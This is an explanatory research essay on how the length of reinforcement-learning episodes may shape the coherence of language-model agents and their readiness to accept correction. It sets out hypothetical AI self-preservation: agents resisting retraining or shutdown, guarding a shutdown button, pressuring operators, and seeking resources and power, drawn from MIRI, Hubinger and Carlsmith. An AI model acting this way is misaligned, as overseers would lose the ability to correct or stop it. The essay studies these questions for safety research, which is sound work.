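# Training episode length and the coherence of language-model agents

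## Episodes, coherence and the argument about corrigibility

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making actions that lead to high scores more likely. Developers use it to turn a language model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant or an agent that works with tools. The training runs in episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task, ending when the model receives its score. An episode's length determines how much of the model's behavior a single score can cover. For several years an episode was usually one reply to one prompt, but now it is often a long series of actions, such as fixing a bug in a large program. One hypothesis is that short episodes partly explain why language models behave differently from one context to the next instead of pursuing steady aims, and that longer episodes will change this. This matters to safety researchers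 because an old argument in their field concludes that an agent with steady aims will tend to resist correction.

### What an episode contains

The model in training is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two versions of this. When the model writes a single reply, its state at step t is the prompt x plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and its action is the next token, yₜ. When the model works as an agent, one action is a whole response, which may contain a command to run. The environment then returns output, and the state includes things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of files it has not opened. In both versions, the reward R typically comes only at the end. Training adjusts the policy π to raise the expected reward, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ is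 a rollout, the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one episode.

A chatbot's training episode might begin with a user asking for a cover letter. The model writes a reply of about 500 tokens, a second network that has learned human preferences scores it, and the episode ends. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes training OpenAI's InstructGPT this way and calls the set-up a bandit environment, the usual name for a problem with one choice and one immediate payoff. If the user comes back an hour later because the letter contained an invented qualification, that episode's reward does not change.

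A coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of the program, searches the files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. Its reward depends on whether the final code passes. In one set-up that Zhang cites, based on real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, some 260 times the length of the chatbot's reply. An agent that guesses badly on turn 3 about where the bug is can lose its reward sixty turns later.

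The episode is easy to confuse with the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the length of the context, which is a property of the model, from the horizon, which is the number of sequential decisions a task requires. A coding task can outgrow the window. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands, may then replace the older history with a summary (compaction), and the episode continues. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses "episode" differently, applying it to agents in deployment and equating it with one context window followed by a stop. The effects of training depend on where the reward falls, regardless of where the window ends.

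### Three senses of coherence

In the debate about episode length, an agent is coherent when it acts for the same ends across time and situations, so that its actions do not defeat each other. A model is not coherent in this sense if it tightens a program's security checks under one prompt and removes them under the next because the tone of the request has changed. Chen and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an agent's steps stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. This definition covers only conduct within a task, so a model could satisfy it while pursuing one aim through all 64 turns of a coding job and a different aim in a fresh run with the same weights.

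Decision theorists use "coherence" in a different sense. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms (for example, it can rank any two options and its rankings never run in a circle), then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument that leads from such results to agents that consistently do whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely, and defends a version of it against the AI researcher Rohin Shah.

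But the theorem contains no reference to time, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* His example is an agent that will not lie now, even if being honest now will cause it to tell five lies later. Its choices at each moment can fit a utility function, but that function changes from one moment to the next. Similarly, a model whose aims switch with every prompt could have perfectly coherent preferences within each conversation.

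A third use of "coherence" concerns randomness. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and measure what share of its error comes from variation between the runs. Low variation does not imply a steady aim, since a model that makes the same arithmetic slip every time scores as fully coherent. An agent with a steady aim can also vary a lot between runs if it pursues that aim clumsily.

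People switch between these meanings without noticing. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, with a single ant at the coherent end and a human at the incoherent end. One reply to the forum post *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* suggests that the judges were really rating how simple the behaviour was, which seems plausible.

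The sense of coherence relevant to safety here is steadiness of aims. An agent that resists shutdown to achieve a later result has to care about that result both when it resists and when the benefit would arrive.

### Why MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural"

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to accept correction, retraining or shutdown from the people responsible for it. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation associated mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposed it as a research goal. MIRI has since become pessimistic about it, and explains why in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

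The argument begins with the claim that an agent, whatever its goal, will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, controlling resources and keeping that goal. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse might learn that its operators plan to retrain it for other work. Even without any fear of death or desire for power, an agent whose goal is to ship parcels would count the retraining as a loss, because it can predict that fewer parcels will leave the warehouse afterwards.

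The next step in the argument is that solving hard problems largely means finding ways around obstacles, including ways that nobody foresaw, and an operator's restriction is one more obstacle to the agent's goal. Developers could try to add an exception, so that the agent suspends its usual problem-solving whenever its operators want to correct it, but MIRI expects such exceptions to be fragile. It also expects training to instil rough proxies for corrigibility, which look right in tests but diverge from actual corrigibility as the system grows more capable.

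Max Harms, who has written at length on corrigibility, explains "anti-natural" as he understands Soares to use the term. In his account, selection for intelligence favours certain ways of thinking, such as keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks, and a goal is anti-natural if it requires thinking that conflicts with those ways of thinking. Minds with such goals are possible but harder to produce.

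MIRI's researchers also tried to specify a corrigible agent mathematically. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints their account, gives the simplest case. An agent has two utility functions, U₁ for doing its job and U₂ for shutting down cleanly, and a button switches it from one to the other. Under U₁, a press of the button would lower the expected U₁ score, so the agent has a reason to guard the button or delete the code behind it. Suppose the designers instead give it a single function V, equal to U₁ if nobody presses the button and to U₂ if somebody does. The agent now has a reason to bring about whichever case has the higher expected score, if need be by frightening its operators into pressing the button. The designers can rescale the two functions so that both have an expected score of, say, 10, but if a setback on the job then lowers the expected U₁ score to 6, the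 agent gains 4 points by getting the button pressed.

Workshops with mathematicians produced no good solution, and MIRI takes the difficulty of the toy problem as a sign that the real one is also hard. Some commenters on the reprint disagree. One maintains that a refined version of an existing proposal, utility indifference, already solves the button puzzle. Another suggests agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank some pairs of outcomes, though whether these agents allow shutdown depends on their decision rule. Harms, who shares much of MIRI's worry, does not know whether the pull away from corrigibility is stronger than an opposite pull, in which a nearly corrigible agent helps its developers repair its remaining faults.

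### The reply from context-bound heuristics

The button puzzle assumes a utility maximiser. Several critics object mainly to this assumption, because animals, companies and language models routinely depart from utility maximisation. *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* develops this objection into an argument, applying MIRI's label "anti-natural" to strong coherence instead of corrigibility. It defines strong coherence as always choosing, at least approximately, the option with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function. It argues that nobody can write a capable system of that kind by hand, and that capable systems come from search processes such as natural selection or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

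According to shard theory, the account of learning behind the post, these processes leave a collection of heuristics, strengthened by past reward, that become active in situations like those in which the reward came. A model might have something like a concern for passing tests when it sees a test suite, and something like tact when a customer is upset, but no overall aim that determines how to trade one off against the other. The author adds that such a system would not rewrite itself into a maximiser, because doing so would lose most of what it now values. If shard theory is right, the anti-naturality argument may be valid but describe a kind of agent that training does not produce.

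A respondent objects that the parts of a mind that happen to work together will get more done than the parts that work against each other, so a small amount of coherence can spread to the rest. The author answers that the weight of each heuristic shifts with context, so there is no fixed group of heuristics that could take over. Neither has data. The dispute also seems to depend on which situations the reward covered in training, which neither mentions. If it covered only single replies, the model had little occasion to form a habit of keeping to one plan over a long stretch. If it covered coding tasks of 64 turns, it will have favoured habits of planning, tracking progress and getting past obstacles, and a set of those habits begins to resemble the agent in MIRI's argument.

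Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks corrigibility is best understood as a way of judging actions, in which the agent asks whether an action follows its instructions and complies even if doing so will lead to its shutdown. He doubts that money pumps put much pressure on such an agent. But he concedes that people will want agents to pursue results over years, and that this pursuit will push against any constraint on it. For example, an agent with a rule against lying may look for a harmful plan that involves no lies.

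### The hypothesis as three claims

The hypothesis about episode length would explain why the heuristics reply fits present models as well as it does, and give a reason to doubt that the reply will fit future models. The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that short episodes do not reward consistency over time. Much of the evidence comes from the training algorithm, since one can check which consequences of an action affect its reward. The nominal episode may be misleading, so Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The claim would be false if training on single replies rewarded a model for setting up a better score in a later conversation. Even if the claim is true, a model could still have steady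 aims, because training that does not reward them need not penalise them, and the model could have picked them up elsewhere.

A bolder claim is that this missing reward explains a good part of the context-dependent behaviour seen today. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning merely draw out a persona the model had already learned from text. If so, the variety in behaviour may come from the text instead. A commenter on MIRI's argument attributes it to limited ability, since models at the time could complete tasks of about two hours by METR's time-horizon measure, whereas most long-term goals take months of planning. If text is the source, a model should shift with context about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. If ability is the limit, more capable models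 should show steadier aims even when their training episodes stay short. The cleanest test would hold the starting model and the tasks fixed, vary only the episode length, and measure how much the model's aims change from prompt to prompt.

The most consequential claim is that longer episodes remove the restraint. Hubinger comes closest to stating it in full. He argues that companies have good commercial reasons to train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business, and that success at these tasks requires acting as a coherent agent. He concludes that enough of this training will probably create such an agent, along with incentives to acquire resources and power. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25 per cent, the highest of the three routes he considered. About two years later he judged that developers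 had still done little training of this kind.

Carlsmith's account allows for a milder outcome, in which an agent pursues a distant result because its instructions call for it and drops the result when they change. During a long task, this would look the same as the outcome Hubinger predicts. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and finds that the shortest setting produces agents that give up too soon while the longest produces agents that keep working on problems they have already solved. These findings concern persistence within a task. To tell Hubinger's prediction from Carlsmith's alternative, an experimenter would have to end the task, issue new instructions, and see whether the old aim still affects what the agent does.

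## Why training does not reward consistency between episodes

The most modest part of the hypothesis, that short episodes do not reward consistency over time, follows largely from how training updates are calculated. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods. These estimate how a slight change to each weight in the network would affect the expected reward, then adjust the weights to increase it. The estimate for one episode includes nothing that happens after the episode ends.

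### The update for one episode

Take an episode of n steps. At step t the model is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives reward rₜ, which may be zero. The probability of a whole rollout τ is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probability that the policy π gives to each action, and the probability that the environment responds with each next state:

P(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) ⋯ π(aₙ|sₙ)

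The expected reward J is the sum, over all possible rollouts τ, of the rollout's probability P(τ) times its total reward, r₁ + … + rₙ. Changing the weights changes how often a given rollout occurs but not its reward. So the gradient ∇J, the list of J's slopes with respect to the weights, is the sum over all rollouts of ∇P(τ) times the total reward.

Calculus supplies the identity ∇P = P · ∇log P, which turns this sum back into an average over rollouts that the model actually produces. The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum, and most of that sum drops out. The starting state and the environment's responses do not depend on the weights, so their slopes are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

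∇J = E[(∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(aₙ|sₙ)) · (r₁ + … + rₙ)]

Each term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The reward determines how far to move them.

This formula multiplies every action by every reward, including rewards that came before it. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, shows exactly why the earlier rewards make no difference. The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is zero. A reward that was already fixed before the action multiplies this average by a constant, and the product is still zero. What remains pairs each action with the rewards from its own step to the end:

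∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ)]

The gradient for an episode counts rewards only up to the episode's last step, rₙ. Suppose an action in Monday's episode leaves behind a file that makes Tuesday's episode easier. The full gradient of the two days' combined reward would include a term that multiplies ∇log π for Monday's action by Tuesday's reward. Training that treats the days as separate episodes adds together one gradient for each day, and neither contains this term. The term is lost where the derivation drops the starting-state distribution, p(s₁), as independent of the weights. That assumption is false for Tuesday, because the same policy helped produce the starting state.

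The formula is simpler still for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the only reward is the final score, so the same number multiplies every term. Developers normally subtract a baseline from this score so that responses below the baseline become less likely. In group-relative methods, the baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt. In the cover-letter example, training makes all 500 or so tokens more likely or all of them less likely.

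### Discounting and the effective horizon

The end of an episode is a hard limit on which consequences count. Reinforcement learning also has a soft limit, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay. The return from step t is rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, so with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. If one branch of a fork gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 a step later, the second branch is better only when γ is above 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, using a toy fork with the same threshold, that changing the discount factor alone can reverse the best policy.

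The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so a common rule of thumb is that the agent takes about 1/(1−γ) future steps into account, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The cut-off is not sharp, since a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its full value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon exactly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 5 per cent, the horizon is 299 steps.

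These figures count steps, so they depend on what a step is. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of control systems for a rotating detonation engine, points out that an agent that acts more often needs more steps to cover the same stretch of time, so credit must be assigned among more actions. For a language model, 100 steps could mean 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph, or 100 turns of a coding task, which is about 200,000 tokens at the rate in the SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites.

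A per-token discount of 0.99 would be useless in that setup, because over 131,000 tokens it would shrink the final reward to almost nothing for early actions. Yang and colleagues report that developers of language models commonly set γ to 1, which they can do because the episodes are finite. Training then counts every reward within the episode in full and ignores anything later, so the choice of where an episode ends matters a great deal.

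### An example with two stages

Suppose a job has two stages, and each stage can follow plan A or plan B. For example, a coding assistant might write the code that stores dates and then the code that displays them, choosing between the same two equally good date formats each time. Each stage earns a reward of 1 under either plan. If both stages use the same plan, the parts fit together and the job earns a further 1.

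Suppose first that training scores each stage as its own episode, so neither score includes the extra point. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward at each stage is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 for any p, so the gradient is zero. A model that picks at random will produce mismatched parts in half of its jobs, and training will not correct this.

When one episode covers both stages and the model can see its first choice while making the second, the job earns 2 + m points on average, where m is the probability that the two choices match. Training therefore pushes m towards 1, but it doesn't favour either option for the first choice. The trained model could start with A in half of its jobs and B in the other half, and still earn the full 3 points every time.

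The result changes if training scores the two stages together but the model cannot see its earlier choice. If it also cannot tell which stage it is in, it must choose A with the same probability p at both. The choices match with probability p² + (1−p)², because both can be A or both can be B, so the expected reward is 2 + p² + (1−p)². This is 2.5 when p is 0.5, 2.82 when p is 0.9, and 3 when p is 0 or 1. The slope, 4p − 2, is negative when p is below 0.5 and positive when it is above, so training moves p away from 0.5 until the model always chooses the plan it slightly favoured at the start.

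A reward for matching choices can produce two different habits. A model with memory learns to read what it has already done and continue in the same way, while a model without memory learns a fixed disposition to make the same choice every time. Within one long run, the choices alone don't show which habit a model has learned. But when a new run starts with an empty context, the model that relies on its history may choose the other plan.

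For corrigibility, it matters whether an agent's aims come from its history or from a fixed disposition. An agent that only follows its history might resist interruption in the middle of a task, but it would lose its aim if it lost the record of it, whereas a fixed disposition would carry over into new runs. Long coding episodes mostly resemble the first case, because earlier turns stay in the model's context, though compaction can remove details. Longer episodes might therefore make agents very consistent within a task without giving them the same aims from one task to the next.

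### Where an episode really ends

So far we have assumed that an episode ends where its designers say it does, but Carlsmith warns against this assumption in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "intuitive episode" for a natural-looking unit at the end of which developers give a reward, such as a game of chess or one exchange with a user. This unit can differ from the "incentivized episode", which is the period that contains the consequences training actually penalizes a model for ignoring. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no gradient can depend on anything that happens after 1 July. It may be much shorter, and finding its length requires examining the training algorithm. The definition concerns only direct pressure from training, so a model could still end up with a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode.

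Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Its designers call each day an episode, but if training teaches it to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. One might expect this, since an agent that always gives starts every day with 10 extra points, and training reinforces whatever behavior goes with high reward.

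An agent trained with plain policy gradients learns to take. If it gave the day before, it gets 10 points for giving and 11 for taking. If it took the day before, it gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking. Taking earns one more point in both cases, and no update credits giving with the 10 extra points it makes available the next day.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that he is still somewhat confused about this. If a surprisingly high reward strengthens whatever the agent just did, then high-reward days should strengthen giving, because an agent that usually gives will usually be giving on those days too. The identity in Siboni's derivation shows why this doesn't happen, at least for plain policy gradients. Yesterday's gift is already fixed when today's agent chooses, so it behaves like a past reward. Suppose an agent gives on 90 per cent of days, and a single weight sets its odds of giving. Each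 point inherited from yesterday's gift pushes that weight up by 0.1 units on the nine days out of ten when the agent gives, and down by 0.9 units on the day it takes. These changes average to zero, so only the extra point for taking has a net effect, and it makes taking more likely.

### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of dilemma on very small agents. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. The reward for a round depends on both moves:

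| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Each defection gains the agent half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The discount factor was zero, so each round was in effect a one-step episode.

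The researchers wanted the agents to defect, because cooperation was a sign that the training was less short-sighted than it looked. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy either by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict. A designer may rely on short-sighted training to keep the system from changing its users.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned to defect, as the derivation predicts. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero.

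Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and ran a control experiment for each. One suspected cause was that the outer layer of selection scored agents over a longer span. To isolate this cause, they replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. In Carlsmith's terms, the outer layer had lengthened the incentivized episode while the intuitive episode stayed the same.

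The other suspected cause was a correlation between an agent's successive moves. Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every round, so a longer span could not be the whole explanation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The researchers isolated this effect with a version of Q-learning that averages the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly receives −½ for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row, which makes cooperation look better.

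In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent mostly cooperated, and this persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. To get this result, the researchers fixed the opening state as cooperation and gave the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without a contrived start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

Even the cooperating runs did not settle on pure cooperation, and the averages for the two actions stayed almost equal. This fits a theoretical result by Bell and colleagues, summarised in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When rewards depend on the learner's own policy, value-based methods such as Q-learning cannot converge on a policy under which a different action looks better. Steady cooperation is such a policy, because an occasional defection from it earns ½ instead of 0.

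We can infer little from agents this small about how strong such effects would be in a language model. But the same rewards and one-round episodes can teach opposite behaviour, depending on the learning rule. Yang and colleagues find that language models are mostly trained with policy gradients, the method under which the agents defected, and that value-based methods remain largely unexplored for language models.

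The researchers also tried context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. In most settings, this cut cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, but with 10 learners and intervals of one round, cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent. Ordinary language-model training has a similar, unintended safeguard. When each episode starts with an unrelated prompt or a fresh copy of a program, one episode has few ways to benefit the next.

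### Exceptions

Training can still favour consistency in several ways that the formula for a single episode leaves out. One comes from pretraining, in which a model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. In a transformer, later positions reuse results computed at earlier ones, so training on an error at the twentieth token also adjusts the computation at the fifth. Pretraining can therefore reward the model for preparing more than one token ahead, even if each prediction is counted as a separate episode.

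In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect by blocking those adjustments. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, normally trained models did well, while the blocked models did little better than a model that always outputs zero. On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the adjustments blocked, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens at all. Most of the information useful at later positions is apparently also useful at earlier ones.

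The gap grew with scale in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments that suggest the same. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation a model does before writing a token mostly concerns the next few tokens, but it extends further ahead when the task requires it.

Training on existing documents pushes a model to prepare for later text but not to influence it, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. A prediction therefore earns no reward for making the rest of the text easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property consequence-blindness and notes that models can lose it once they train on text they generated themselves. A commenter adds that reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning removes the property, because each token then becomes input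 to the tokens that follow.

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a document in the way it began. But the next document may come from a writer with the opposite aims, and the same model has to continue that one too. So pretraining seems likely to favour consistency within a context and variety between contexts.

A grader can also score a short episode on the later consequences they predict. Someone grading the cover letter might mark it down for the invented qualification because employers check such things, even though any check would be weeks away. Carlsmith notes that a supervisor who perfectly predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually bring could produce the same gradients as one who waits and counts them. He still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode, because the gradients depend on the forecast rather than on what actually happens.

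A company that wants long-term profit might reward an agent each day for actions that look likely to lead to it. Carlsmith thinks that with good enough oversight, the highest-scoring policy could be one that really does pursue long-term profit.

A grader's preferences can also produce consistency by accident. Suppose that graders in the two-stage example prefer plan A and give it 1.2 points instead of 1. Even if they score the stages separately, the expected reward for each is 1 + 0.2p, and training pushes p towards 1. The model ends up choosing A everywhere, although it was never rewarded for matching its choices. This works only for qualities that are visible in a single transcript, because a grader who reads one conversation cannot tell whether the model gave the next user the opposite answer.

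Selection between models can also favor agents that sacrifice results in one episode for better results in a later one. Carlsmith imagines developers who have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep whichever does best in the last game. If an agent can do better in that game by sacrificing earlier ones, this procedure gives it some advantage, even if the updates after each game do not. Developers make a similar selection when they choose which version of a language model to release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* includes this choice in a diagram of the outcomes that an AI's actions can influence. One of those outcomes is that the cognitive pattern behind the actions goes on to have influence in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI whose final goal is this influence, whether or not achieving it means giving up reward.

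A company that compared candidate models on how steadily they behave over a thousand conversations would be selecting for consistency between episodes, which can't be seen in any single episode. Carlsmith expects that outer loops like this may be much weaker than gradient descent. That seems right, because picking one candidate out of ten gives at most about 3.3 bits of information, while gradient descent uses every scored episode in a training run.

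But a weak pressure can still have visible effects. In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, and context swapping did not prevent it.

For language models, the most important exception may be that all episodes adjust the same weights. An update that makes a model more candid about a failing test could also make it more candid about a medical question, if the network handles the two similarly. A comment on the forum post *Physics of RL* argues more generally that training on diverse environments may favour patterns of thinking that work in all of them, if what the model learns in one transfers to the others.

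Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a theory of why such transfer might be common. To predict text well, a model has to learn to generate realistic human dialogue and characters. According to the summary in *From personas to intentions*, later training then selects and refines one relatively stable persona from among these characters. If this is right, single-reply episodes alone could give a chatbot much the same character everywhere, because each episode strengthens the same persona.

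Shared weights can restore part of the missing reward in the two-stage example. Suppose that training scores the stages separately but counts the extra point for a match towards the later stage, because that episode starts from the code that the earlier one left. The model cannot see which plan the earlier episode used, but the same weights produced that choice, so it was A with probability p. At the later stage, A therefore earns 1 + p on average and B earns 2 − p, so the slope is 2p − 1. This is half the slope under joint scoring, because the earlier choice gets no credit for making a match more likely. It still has the same sign, and it is large enough to drive the model towards one fixed plan.

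### When training penalises consistency

Without such exceptions, scoring the stages separately does not change p. A model that chooses plan A 95 per cent of the time after pretraining will keep doing so, apart from random drift. Krueger and colleagues stress in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it. For example, a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them. Short episodes therefore do not remove steady aims that a model already has, so long as those aims do not reduce its reward.

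Training penalises consistency that lowers the reward within an episode. If an agent loses 1 point each day by giving 10 points to its successor, policy gradients train it to stop. The same can happen when users want different things. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users give plan A 1.2 points and plan B 0.8, and the other half do the reverse. A model that always chooses the same plan averages 1 point, while a model that works out which plan each user prefers and chooses it averages 1.2.

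Here training rewards context-dependent behaviour. Longer conversations would not change this, because each episode would still contain only one user. To reward consistency, the developers would need a grader who compares the model's answers to both kinds of user, or who judges every answer by the same standard whatever the user prefers.

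## How much context-dependent behaviour comes from episode length

Short episodes mostly leave a model's existing habits unchanged, so they are unlikely to be the original source of its inconsistency. More likely, the inconsistency comes from something else and short episodes fail to remove it. We therefore want to know how much of a model's context-dependent behaviour would disappear if each score covered a longer stretch of its actions and everything else stayed the same.

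### Five rival causes

A model trained to predict text by many authors can adopt whichever aims suit the current document. Later training can also teach it to behave differently in different contexts. For example, a model trained on both bug reports and conversations with distressed users may learn separate habits for each. If some graders reward bluntness and others reward tact, it may learn to guess which kind is grading it. Training may also stop before the model has fully learned even the behaviour that the scores favour. Finally, a deployed model that starts each conversation with an empty context has no record of its earlier choices, so it cannot use them to stay consistent.

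Each of these causes leads to its own prediction, and researchers could test each one without changing the length of an episode:

| Cause | Prediction | Test at a fixed episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on many authors | Behaviour shifts with tone, genre and apparent speaker, about as much before reinforcement learning as after it | Give the same prompts to the model before and after reinforcement learning |
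| Mixed training tasks | Aims differ between kinds of task but stay steady within each kind | Train one copy on a single kind of task and another on a mixture |
| Inconsistent preference labels | Behaviour varies most on questions where graders disagree | Regrade the same replies by one standard and retrain |
| Incomplete optimization | Inconsistency keeps falling as training continues | Train for longer on the same episodes |
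| Deployment without memory | The model contradicts itself in fresh conversations but not when it can read its earlier choices | Give the trained model a record of those choices |

If episode length matters too, longer episodes should reduce inconsistency even when the starting model, the tasks, the grading standard and the amount of training stay the same. The reduction should be largest within a run, where the model can see its own history.

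Comparing older models with newer ones does not show how much context-dependent behaviour comes from episode length. When developers moved from scoring cover letters to scoring bug fixes, they lengthened the episode, but they also changed the task, scored the output with software tests instead of a network that predicts human preferences, and gave the model a long record of its own actions to read. If a 2026 coding agent behaves more consistently than a 2022 chatbot, the cause could be any of these changes or the newer model's much greater ability.

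### Variation at a fixed episode length

Episode length cannot explain differences in behaviour between models that had identical fine-tuning. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on synthetic documents about the principles each was supposed to hold. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model generalised towards the value in its own documents, so the earlier text determined which broader value the narrow examples taught.

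A prompt can also shift a model's character without any training. Anthropic measured this with persona vectors, patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The researchers used system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The pattern became active before the model began to reply, and it predicted which persona the reply would show. This is what we would expect if pretraining had taught the model many characters and the prompt selected one. It also fits Anthropic's persona theory, which treats human-like behaviour as a default and not mainly something developers have to instil.

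Some variation is deliberate. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses differ between versions of the model and between languages. One of the paper's four scales runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic wants Claude to apply its values contextually, so it may have intended Claude to reply more warmly about a quarrel with a friend than about a job offer. Differences between languages are harder to justify this way, but longer episodes might not remove them. A user who writes in Spanish will usually continue in Spanish, so even a long episode would seldom contain both Spanish and English replies to score together.

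### Experiments that vary the training length

Three experiments directly vary the length of training episodes. They all measure how well models perform tasks, not whether the models' aims stay the same from prompt to prompt.

In the study closest to the hypothesis, *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to complete online tasks by clicking, typing and searching. They capped training episodes at 5, 10 or 20 actions. After each round, using only the successful attempts, they made the actions in them more likely, which amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the tests, every agent could take up to 30 actions, although most tasks needed only about six.

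Agents trained with a cap of 5 actions per episode learned quickly and then got worse with further training. In the tests, they often stopped too early, even with plenty of actions left. Only quick solutions can earn a reward under such a tight cap, so training reinforces finishing fast, and the agents kept this habit when they had more room. This is fairly direct evidence that the length of a training episode affects what an agent does in a longer run. However, a tight cap also produces fewer and shorter successes to learn from, which may explain part of the result. Shen and colleagues identify this shortage of data as a core problem with short caps.

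Longer caps caused a different problem. A success after 20 actions makes all 20 more likely, including any random clicks, so these agents learned slowly and at first treated aimless wandering as rewarding. A larger experiment on 427 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark shows how much this can reduce performance. The untrained model solved 55.8 per cent of the tasks. Training with a cap of 10 raised this to 59.1 per cent, while training with a cap of 30 lowered it to 45.2 per cent. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8 per cent.

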